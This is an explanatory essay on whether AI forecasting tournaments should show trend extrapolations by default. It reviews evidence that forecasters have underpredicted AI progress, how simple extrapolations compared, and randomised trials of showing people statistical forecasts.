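# Whether forecasting tournaments should show trend extrapolations on AI questions by default

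## What is a default trend extrapolation, and why would a tournament show one?

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities or numbers for future events, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Many tournaments now include questions about artificial intelligence, such as how high the best model will score on some test by a given date, how much computation developers will use to train their largest models, or when an AI system will reach some milestone. These questions often come with a history of past values. Anyone with a spreadsheet can fit a curve to those values and extend it into the future, and a forecast made this way is called a trend extrapolation. It is a default trend extrapolation if the question page shows it to every forecaster before they answer, without their asking for it.

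### How tournaments and panels work

Some tournaments are open only to invited participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions and 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier contests). Metaculus is an open website that runs themed tournaments and divides the prize money according to how accurate people were and how much they forecast.

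In an expert panel, the same specialists repeatedly answer new questions, with or without scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The organisers score the answers and tie part of the pay to accuracy.

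A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the rules that determine which answer counts as correct. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a question about the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019. Its criteria named a public database run by a famine early-warning service, the entries to look up, and the weekly window in which the organisers would check. Metaculus likens such criteria to a legal contract and keeps them separate from a background section, which gives forecasters context and affects the outcome only if the criteria are incomplete. A trend line on Metaculus would therefore belong in the background section. Other sites may use that section differently. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the background section is where forecasters learn how the staff will judge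 the answer.

AI questions take the same form. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) asked forecasters to predict the best score as of several dates on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. It was open for forecasts from July 2022 until June 2025.

Forecasters then give one probability on a yes/no question, or divide 100% among the possible answers if there are several. If the question asks for a number, they may draw a probability distribution. They can revise their forecasts as news comes in.

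The most common measure of accuracy in this literature is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened, where the answer that came true counts as 1 and every other answer as 0. Lower scores are better. For example, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a probability of 2.3% to the gold-level result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Scoring only the outcome that came true gives (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the squared error on the other outcome, to which they had given 97.7%, gives about 1.91, on a scale from 0 to 2.

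The public forecasting site GJ Open scores forecasts from 0 to 2. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of a 70% forecast on something that happens, which scores 0.18. Benjamin and colleagues, who ran a large trial of machine predictions on a tournament site, also report scores from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question, these scores are double what they would be on a 0-to-1 scale, so a gain of 0.03 in their results would be 0.015 on that scale.

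The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes and rejects a simpler rule, in which the score is the probability a forecaster gave to the right answer. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 80% likely would expect 0.68 points from saying 80% and 0.80 points from saying 100%, so they would do better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and 0.40 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when the honest answer has the best expected score. Under a proper rule, forecasters have a reason to use a trend line if they think it is informative, and no reason to copy it if they think it is wrong.

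Finally, an aggregate forecast is a single forecast that a platform computes from many people's forecasts. Metaculus takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, GJ Open plots the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative starts with a plain mean. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median in the 2022 tournament was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. Aggregating improves accuracy because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. Metaculus notes that this works only if the whole group doesn't lean the same way, and much of the argument over trend lines is about that condition.

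### Running a trend forward

Many quantities in AI have grown by a roughly constant factor in equal stretches of time. The natural summary of such growth is the doubling time *d*, the time the quantity takes to double, and the extrapolation is then

value(*t*) = value(0) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where value(0) is the latest value and *t* is the time since then, in the same unit as *d*.

As an invented example, suppose the best AI model today can complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person one hour. Researchers call this task length the model's time horizon. If the time horizon has doubled every six months, the formula gives 1 × 2^(18/6), or 8 hours, in 18 months. With a doubling time of nine months it gives 4 hours, so a modest disagreement about the past trend changes the forecast by a factor of two. On a chart where each step up the vertical axis is one doubling, the formula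 is a straight line with slope 1/*d*, where *d* is the doubling time. It can be fitted by drawing the best straight line through the logarithms of the past values.

A trend line gives a single number, but forecasters in a tournament often have to give a probability. Converting one to the other requires an estimate of how far such lines tend to miss. Suppose past 18-month extrapolations have missed in both directions along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The chance that the time horizon exceeds 16 hours, one doubling above the line, is then about 16%. That figure is less precise than it looks, because it depends on the choice of curve, the stretch of history it is fitted to, and a guess about the misses that may be based on very little data.

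The formula also has no upper limit. A test score of 60% cannot double, so a platform would need a different curve to extrapolate benchmark percentages.

### What a question page can show

A tournament can show forecasters only the question, a finished machine forecast, or one of several options in between. The table sets these out for the invented example, where the question is whether any model will have a time horizon above 16 hours in 18 months' time.

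| The page holds | The forecaster reads | Left for the forecaster to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question text only | The wording and the resolution criteria | Where things stand, how fast they move, the probability |
| Latest value | "1 hour today" | How fast things move, the probability |
| Chart of past data | 7.5 minutes 18 months ago, then 15, 30 and 60 minutes at six-month intervals | Whether the growth goes on, the probability |
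| Chart with a fitted line | The same points, and a line that reaches 8 hours | How far off the line may be |
| Stated model probability | "16%" | Whether to believe the model |

Everything down to the chart of past data is a matter of record, but the fitted line is a forecast made by whoever runs the site. Adding the line changes less than it might seem to, because most people who see four points rising steadily will continue them by eye. Benjamin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people forecast a trending series more accurately from a graph than from a table. Any benefit claimed for the line therefore has to be a benefit over showing the chart alone.

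Organisers have tried most of these designs. In the monthly panel, forecasters get historical baselines and background with each question, and where such data exist the organisers build them into the tool for entering answers. They do this because forecasting is slow and tiring, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. In spring 2026, panelists had to forecast the time horizon that METR, a research organisation, would measure for AI models at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

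The practice of showing forecasters charts and fitted lines comes from geopolitical forecasting. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran the *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* to try to combine human judgment with machine forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues ran a trial for it in which one group saw charts of past data, a second also saw the forecast of a statistical model called ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values, and a third could adjust the model. A control group had neither charts nor machine predictions. The questions covered topics such as politics, disease and prices. No randomised trial seems to have done the same with AI questions, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence for designing AI tournaments.

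### What "by default" adds

A platform could fit the trend line but show it only to forecasters who press a button. Those forecasters would probably be the ones who look for past data anyway. Benjamin and colleagues summarise research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to prefer advice from people to the same advice from a machine and to forgive a machine's errors less readily. If that holds in tournaments, some of the forecasters who stand furthest from the trend will never ask to see it, but a default display would reach them.

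A default extrapolation also has a drawback, because it reaches forecasters who would have thought the question through on their own. When everyone has seen the trend line before answering, no one can tell afterwards what the crowd would have predicted without it.

Forecasting sites already face a similar problem with the crowd's forecast, which people can also see before making their own. Metaculus hides it for a while after a question opens, so that the first few predictions do not bias later ones, and lets users switch it off altogether. GJ Open shows its consensus graph and explains in its FAQ that the graph is meant to inform people, not to anchor them against a "number to beat", though this explanation may have little effect on someone looking at the graph.

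Even if a tournament showed trend extrapolations by default, many question pages would not change, because an extrapolation requires a series of past data. In the geopolitical trial, only 177 of the 398 questions had a historical chart. AI tournaments also include questions without such a series, such as whether a legislature will pass a certain law.

### Why show one, and why not

One reason to show a trend extrapolation is that forecasters have tended to predict too little AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks. When most forecasters err in the same direction, taking the median does not correct the error, but a number from outside the group might. An extrapolation also takes little work to produce. Benjamin and colleagues built a system that found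 the data and fitted the models automatically, sometimes with only a couple of hours' notice of a new data source. They wanted forecasters to anchor on an impartial benchmark because they expected it to reduce noise and outliers. Their questions were about geopolitics, but there is some reason to think that AI also has trends worth anchoring on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, counts trends in computing power and the regularity of scaling laws (the steady relation between a model's size and its performance) among the inputs with real predictive signal.

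The same anchoring is also the first objection to showing a trend line by default. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes how people settle on a value before they engage deeply with a task and then adjust from there. The worry is that they adjust too little. If many people do this with one line, the result is herding, in which forecasts move toward each other and their errors no longer cancel. If a hundred forecasters' errors would otherwise average to zero, and each forecaster moves halfway toward a line that is three hours too high, their average becomes an hour and a half too high. Adding more forecasters would not help. Benjamin and colleagues warned that their own design could lead people who trust the models too much to stop adding what they privately know. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises a related concern that language models may confirm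 and harden errors already shared by the forecasters who consult them. The evidence for herding on existing sites is thin. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports little herding among Metaculus users, though those users were not looking at a model's forecast. The other objection is that AI trends flatten. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, as scores near the top of the scale, and they want monitoring systems that can detect breaks in a trend as well as continue it. A default line fitted just before such a break would mislead every forecaster on the question.

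## Have forecasters underpredicted AI progress, and would a trend line have done better?

The argument for showing trend extrapolations starts with forecasters' apparent tendency to underpredict AI progress. Contests and surveys since 2021 mostly support this, with one large exception. It is harder to tell whether a trend line would have been more accurate, because for many AI quantities forecasters had only a few past values, old values, or a trend too steep to seem believable.

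### Contests and surveys since 2021

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level; a test of video recognition; and a test of how well systems recognise images altered to fool them.

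Forecasters predicted a top MMLU score of 57.1% for June 2022, but the best system scored 67.5%. According to Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), forecasters had given very little probability to scores as high as the first-year results. He adds that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. Progress on the altered images was slow, so the surprise was mostly about language models. *Language models surprised us*, which reviews forecasting contests from 2021 and 2022, concludes that the pace of these models surprised both machine learning researchers and superforecasters.

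The next large test was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included domain experts and superforecasters. It ran from June to October, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so participants were still revising their forecasts after the first surprises in Steinhardt's contest. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four of the AI questions. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks in the table, tests reading comprehension on long passages.

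| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each of these outcomes less likely than not, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts on all four. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same few generations of large language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and the systems that reached gold level at the Olympiad descended from those models. The table is therefore closer to a record of one big surprise than of four separate ones, which makes it weaker evidence of a standing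 bias than it looks.

Forecasters seem to have underpredicted AI progress again at the end of 2025. LEAP, the monthly expert panel, asked its members to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030.

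The test is very small, however. A reader who commented on the Institute's post pointed out that the hard subset held 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. The panel's forecast of 14% therefore amounts to about two problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the panel was too low by about three problems on a single test. When the survey opened, the four leading models had solved one problem each, but not all the same one. Between them they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI models could already do as a group.

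LEAP's organisers usually give panelists a historical baseline. If they did so here, panelists saw a starting score of about 7%, which may have held their forecasts down. Forecasters can anchor on the latest value when it is shown alone, and on a fast-moving benchmark that anchor will be too low.

### A survey that mostly came close

The best evidence on the other side is a survey by AI Digest, which explains AI developments to general readers. Around the start of 2025, it asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the answers. Two starting values in the table below have a second figure because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, as the survey was getting under way.

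| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
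| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified, and slightly too low on OSWorld. Its only large miss was on Cybench, where it was off by 20 points. Some respondents also gave a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. These ranges contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, so on the whole the respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well there. On revenue, the ranges contained the result only 58% of the time.

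The forecasts were accurate partly by luck. Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast made before o3 came out was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it. The overall median matched the result because it combined forecasts from people who had not seen the news with forecasts from people who slightly overreacted to it. The RE-Bench result might also have been higher if anyone had tested the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in which case the forecast would have been too low.

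The respondents were not typical forecasters either. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Belief in fast progress doesn't seem to explain why they did well, since those who expected such machines only after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks, though the difference was not statistically significant. The short horizon probably mattered more, because errors about the rate of progress had only a year to grow, compared with two or three years for the XPT's AI questions.

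Metaculus has also defended its record on AI. It analyzed all its AI questions and found that the community's forecasts clearly beat naive baselines, and did better on questions with numerical answers than on yes/no questions. Critics had described the yes/no forecasts as near chance, citing a Brier score of 0.207. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the forecasts were better than chance, though not by a wide margin. Beating a constant 50% forecast is also much easier than beating a line fitted to past data.

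### How a simple extrapolation compared

The XPT is the only large comparison between forecasters and an extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute scored two simple algorithms on the same questions as the participants. One predicted that each quantity would stay at its latest value (a no-change forecast), and the other continued the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either algorithm. The median of their forecasts did better, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the extrapolation.

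This is a weaker argument for trend lines on AI questions than it appears. The Institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. On a question about whether someone will use a nuclear weapon, the no-change forecast and the trend forecast are both "no", which is very likely to be right. A no-change forecast is bound to do badly on a benchmark that AI systems are rapidly mastering. It still matched the individual forecasters over the whole set, so questions on which little changed must have strongly influenced the overall result. The pooled result therefore does not show how well the extrapolation did on the AI questions.

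On the climate questions, forecasters erred in the opposite direction, expecting too much progress. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Forecasters therefore don't always underrate new technology. If the amount captured had barely grown in the years before 2022, a fitted line would have pulled these forecasts down, just as one might have pulled the AI forecasts up. The ability to correct errors in both directions is a better argument for showing an extrapolation than any particular theory about AI.

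On AI questions, whether a trend line would have beaten forecasters depends largely on the history available when they made their forecasts. MATH had been public for only a few months when Steinhardt's contest began, and early language models had scored below 15% in nearly all of its subjects. A line through those scores would have been nearly flat and would have missed what followed by at least as much as the forecasters did. The same method applied a year later, after scores had jumped, would have produced a very steep line.

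The Cybench forecasts in the AI Digest survey favour extrapolation more clearly. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI suggests two reasons from these explanations why the median was too low. Some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend and remarked only that the tasks were hard. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about good scores, because a high score on a security benchmark might suggest a dangerous model and bring more scrutiny. A trend line would have supplied the extrapolation that the first group left out, but it would not have addressed the second group's belief, except perhaps by making it stand out as a departure from the trend.

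Extending the trend would also have underpredicted revenue. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, as they thought it had been. Tripling the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion gives about $14 billion, close to the median forecast of $16 billion. That starting figure was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies were at roughly $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still more than a third below the actual $30.4 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

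The SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath questions had similar problems with the displayed data. The survey's organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after opening it, and some people's explanations reasoned from 55% on SWE-bench Verified when the best score was already about 72%. On FrontierMath, the displayed score of 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final answer came from tests by Epoch AI, whose results tend to be lower. Epoch's highest score for o3 was about 19%. A trend line drawn through such data repeats its errors, and they are harder to notice because the line looks neat.

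Even forecasters who used the past rate of improvement arrived at different numbers. RE-Bench forecasts between 0.9 and 1.2 came mostly from respondents who relied on earlier rates, but it was not always clear which data they had used. Some forecasts were above 1.82, roughly the benchmark's maximum. On SWE-bench Verified, several forecasters expected a familiar growth pattern, in which scores approach the maximum quickly once they start climbing steeply. They forecast about 90%, but the best score was 81%.

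Some underpredictions were on questions with no trend line. AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models, a yes-or-no question with hardly any past changes to extrapolate from. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. Many had thought it unlikely that models could help people with only basic training to make such weapons.

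### What forecasters did with trends they already knew

Showing a trend line helps only if forecasters don't know the trend or have failed to use it. Teams in the XPT wrote down their reasoning, and their notes on two questions about the inputs to AI development show that several teams knew the past trend and decided against extrapolating it. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected these notes and compared the forecasts with estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI.

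One of the questions concerned training efficiency. AlexNet was a breakthrough image-recognition system of 2012, and later methods could reach the same accuracy with less computation. By May 2019 they needed 44 times less, after seven years of improvement, which works out at a doubling in efficiency about every 16 months. Participants had to predict the factor for the end of 2024 and of 2030. One team did the extrapolation explicitly, treating 44 as the value for 2020:

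44 × 44^(4/7) ≈ 382 in 2024, and 44 × 44^(10/7) ≈ 9,768 in 2030

Many teams used numbers like these for their higher forecasts, but others doubted that the growth would last. A member of one team thought that such rapid improvement is hard to sustain and usually falls back toward the average. Another team noted that the published table of results had few entries and rarely changed, so it tried to allow for long periods with no improvement.

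Overall, the forecasters who doubted that the trend would continue had more influence. Past growth was about 72% a year. For 2024 to 2030, the superforecasters' low and high forecasts implied growth of 23% to 58% a year, and the experts' implied 41% to 70%, so both ranges were below the past rate. A fitted line on the question page would have shown several of these teams a number they had already worked out and discounted.

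The other question was how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment. For 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Epoch AI later estimated that the largest training run of 2023 had already cost about $60 million. The growth rates differed much more. From 2024 to 2050, the superforecasters' forecasts implied that spending would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts' by 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch AI's range, based on historical trends, was 34% to 91.4%. Over six years, annual growth of 11% multiplies spending by about 1.9, 34% by 5.8, and 91.4% by 49.

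These ranges are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI relied on research that came out after the tournament closed, and its range was meant for the next stretch of growth rather than an average over 26 years, during which spending would have to slow at some point. Still, the choice of range greatly changes the estimate from Epoch AI's model of when AI will become transformative, meaning that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year. With the model's default inputs, the median date was 2036. When Hadshar used the XPT forecasts for spending and training efficiency instead, the median moved to 2065 with the superforecasters' numbers and 2052 with the experts'. Spending growth made more difference than any other input.

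If Epoch AI's figures are roughly right, discussion among the participants made the spending forecasts worse. The experts' forecasts started far above the superforecasters' and fell a long way after the two groups talked, while the superforecasters' rose only a little. Such a large shift was unusual for the tournament. On existential threats, its main subject, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. A trend line might have given the experts a reason to keep their higher spending forecasts, but the teams' notes make it doubtful that the right line was available.

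One team looked up a trend from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Continued from 2018, the trend put the cost of the largest experiment at about $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budget of the largest companies. The team also noticed that actual costs had already fallen below the trend. It implied that the largest experiment of 2021 would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, but they estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, cost only $4.6 million. If the tournament had shown this trend line to everyone, forecasters would have seen a figure more than 3,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was too low, but it was more than half of that estimate.

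The teams were right to reject that trend. Their mistake came afterwards, when some concluded that costs were stuck at around $10 million and would stay near that level. They expected slow growth because technology companies were cutting costs, cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size, and developers might run short of training text. One team expected that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model designed to make better use of its training data. Each argument was reasonable at the time, but together they made a forecast of little change seem well supported. Some teams did list reasons for higher spending, such as competition between rich companies, rivalry between the United States and China, and the money to be made from better AI, but these had less effect on the medians.

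### Why people expect too little

A common explanation is that people have a poor intuition for compounding. They tend to picture growth as the same amount added each year, when the amount added gets larger. If a quantity starts at 10 and doubles every year, it reaches 320 after five years, while someone who adds 10 each year expects 60. A fitted line directly corrects this mistake by calculating the compounding and showing the result.

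The notes on training efficiency suggest that trouble with compounding is not the whole explanation. The team that arrived at 9,768 compounded without difficulty, and the teams that went lower mostly did so because they doubted the growth would continue. Forecasters who remember the decades when AI delivered less than people promised also have reason to be sceptical. For these sceptics, a trend line is more evidence for an argument they have already considered. It might still help if the page also showed how often similar trends had continued, since that would address their reason for doubt.

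Forecasters can also be attached to the status quo and predict values that barely differ from today's. In the XPT spending question, one team described its lower forecasts as present costs times a modest multiplier. The LEAP survey of late 2025 has a similar example. New hires with up to a year of experience then made up about 7% of hiring at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% until 2040. The question is still open and that forecast may turn out to be right, but it is surprising to expect so little change in a share that had halved within two years.

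Superforecasters have particular reason to expect little change, because their records come largely from questions about politics and world events, where most of the dramatic events that could happen by a deadline do not happen. The XPT results confirm that this is usually a good policy, since a no-change forecast did as well as the individual participants across the 38 questions. But it leads to large errors on a benchmark like OSWorld, where the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year.

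## Did forecasts improve when a tournament showed people statistical predictions?

Seeing a statistical prediction improved the typical forecaster's accuracy little, if at all, and improved the crowd's combined forecast slightly more. The large trials were all in geopolitical forecasting. Benjamin and colleagues ran the biggest one for IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition on SAGE, a website they had built.

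### The 2019 trial

The trial ran from April to November 2019 and had 398 questions, which stayed open for 87 days on average. An outside team recruited forecasters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $20 a week to make at least five forecasts. The most accurate could also win prizes of $50 to $200.

Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned 547 of these people to three versions of the site. Group B had the charts and a news search tool. Group C also had the ARIMA forecast, which is a weighted mix of a series' recent values or changes and the model's recent errors. If a quantity wanders without a clear direction, the forecast stays close to the latest value. Group D could switch between models, choose which stretch of history to fit, and adjust the result. Earlier research had found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they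 can modify it.

The control group had 538 people from the same pool of workers, but they used a different website, which the programme's testers ran. If their results differed from those of B, C or D, any difference between the two sites could be the reason. Differences among B, C and D can be attributed to what the page showed.

The scores in the table are standardised, so that on each question the average forecast scores 0 and the spread of scores is 1. Lower scores are better.

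| Group | What forecasters saw | People | Mean | Median | Best quarter scored below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No chart or model | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| B | Chart | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| C | Chart and ARIMA forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| D | Chart and adjustable models | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

On average, the groups that could see models' predictions beat the group that saw only charts, but all three did worse than the control group. The gap between B and C is 0.012, which is tiny when the spread of scores is about 1. The chart-only group came last on every measure. However, the control group's website may have been better in other ways, and its users made more forecasts each (148 against 134), so these results don't establish that charts hurt.

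Skilled forecasters did benefit from seeing the model's predictions. On questions with a chart, they scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for skilled forecasters in the control group (lower is better). Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people need some expertise to know when to use a model's prediction.

That conclusion may be too strong. The skilled forecasters appear to be the best-scoring quarter of each group, rather than people the researchers had identified beforehand. The best quarter of a group can look better because the group's scores are more spread out, and group C had the widest spread of the four (1.143, against 0.958 in the control group). Perhaps the model made some people more accurate and others less accurate for reasons unrelated to skill. A few very bad model forecasts that some people followed would produce this pattern.

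The adjustable models don't seem to have helped. People rarely used the controls. Group D had the best mean of the three SAGE groups, but it did not do well on the questions with charts, so its advantage must have come from the other questions, where there was no model to adjust.

### An earlier trial

An earlier, similar trial in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition in 2018 gave a different result. In *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2018), Beger and Ward, who built the statistical models for the SAGE team, analysed almost 49,000 forecasts on 156 questions, made by unpaid volunteers and Mechanical Turk workers. They estimated that seeing a chart helped slightly and seeing a model's forecast hurt slightly. Both effects were very small compared with the differences between people and between questions.

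Even these small effects are doubtful. Only about a third of the questions had data to show, so the rest are a check on whether the groups were alike to begin with. The table gives the volunteers' average Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Volunteers' page | Questions with a chart and a model forecast | Questions without data |
|---|---|---|
| No chart or model | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Chart | 0.23 | 0.26 |
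| Chart and model forecast | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Volunteers who could see charts beat those who could not by 0.05, both on questions that had charts and on questions that had none. Volunteers who could see model forecasts were the least accurate group, but they were at least as far behind on questions where they saw no forecast. The simplest explanation is that the three groups differed in forecasting ability. Beger and Ward also considered whether charts teach people to think about baselines and so improve their other forecasts. They found this hard to reconcile with the data because volunteers who saw both charts and model forecasts showed no such benefit.

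The sample of paid workers is larger. On questions with both a chart and a model forecast, workers who saw them scored 0.38 and those who did not scored 0.39.

Part of the reason may be that people ignored the models. Beger and Ward picked out ten questions on which the model did better than every group of people. Its Brier score was 55% better than average, yet volunteers who could see its forecasts scored 24% worse than average. Paid workers scored about the same with or without the forecasts. People who moved far toward the model's forecasts would have done much better. However, the volunteer groups were small, and the one that saw the model had 40 people.

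### What the crowd gained

IARPA mainly wanted one good forecast per question, so the aggregate forecasts mattered more than individual scores. In 2019 the best aggregate from SAGE had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% lower than the control group's best aggregate, which scored 0.3398. IARPA also reports a 10% gain in accuracy over the human-only baseline in its summary of the programme. The gain was small relative to how much scores vary from question to question. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread, was 0.126, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

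It would be a mistake to read the 10% as the benefit of showing people models. The best SAGE aggregate used the forecasts of both crowds, its own and the control group's. It also used a different formula for combining them, and it added the machine forecasts as if they were extra forecasters. Benjamin and colleagues estimated afterwards how much each step contributed to the total gain of 0.0333:

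| Step | Cumulative gain in Brier score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE's formula, applied to the control group's forecasts | 0.010 | 31% |
| The same formula, applied to both crowds together | 0.032 | 97% |
| Machine forecasts added to the aggregate | 0.0333 | 100% |

About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from adding the SAGE forecasters to the control group, which doubled the crowd. Some of that could reflect what the SAGE forecasters learned from charts and models, but a larger crowd would probably have helped anyway. Almost a third came from the formula alone. The formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and it pushed averages toward 0% or 100% because they tend to be too cautious. It differed from rival formulas mainly in pushing less, especially early in the season.

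The method used to combine forecasts can matter more than what forecasters see. In *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) compared several methods on the same forecasts, which 2,240 people and three statistical models had made on 375 questions from the competition. An unweighted average that favoured recent forecasts scored 0.321. Weighting people by their records and pushing the average toward the extremes improved this to 0.304, and a neural network that learned whose forecasts to weight more heavily on which questions reached 0.251. The test used past data, so it may overstate the neural network's advantage, but an improvement of about a fifth is much larger than anything the trials found from showing people the models' predictions.

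Benjamin and colleagues also made a more direct comparison, using only questions for which their strongest model was available. Aggregate forecasts from crowds who could see model forecasts before answering had Brier scores 6% better than those from crowds who could not. Adding model forecasts to the aggregate improved the score by another 2% to 3%. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own, though they were consistent throughout the trial. For comparison, a recommendation system that chose the questions at the top of each person's list improved Brier scores by up to 7%, and that result was significant.

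The statistical models were accurate enough to be worth consulting. On 153 questions, ARIMA and a simple average of two statistical models both beat the average human forecast and came slightly behind the best aggregate of people who had seen only charts. Simple models did better than complex ones such as a recurrent neural network. The models and the crowd also tended to do badly on different questions (the correlation between their scores was only 0.3), so combining them can offset the mistakes of each.

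Showing people the model first could reduce that advantage. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions in which a person and a machine answer separately and a second person breaks any tie. In its simulations, this arrangement was less likely to beat both the machine and a majority vote of people when human and machine decisions were more strongly correlated. The paper also cites a meta-analysis which found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. The 6% gain in the 2019 trial is some evidence that showing the model can still improve forecasts, but it is too uncertain to be conclusive.

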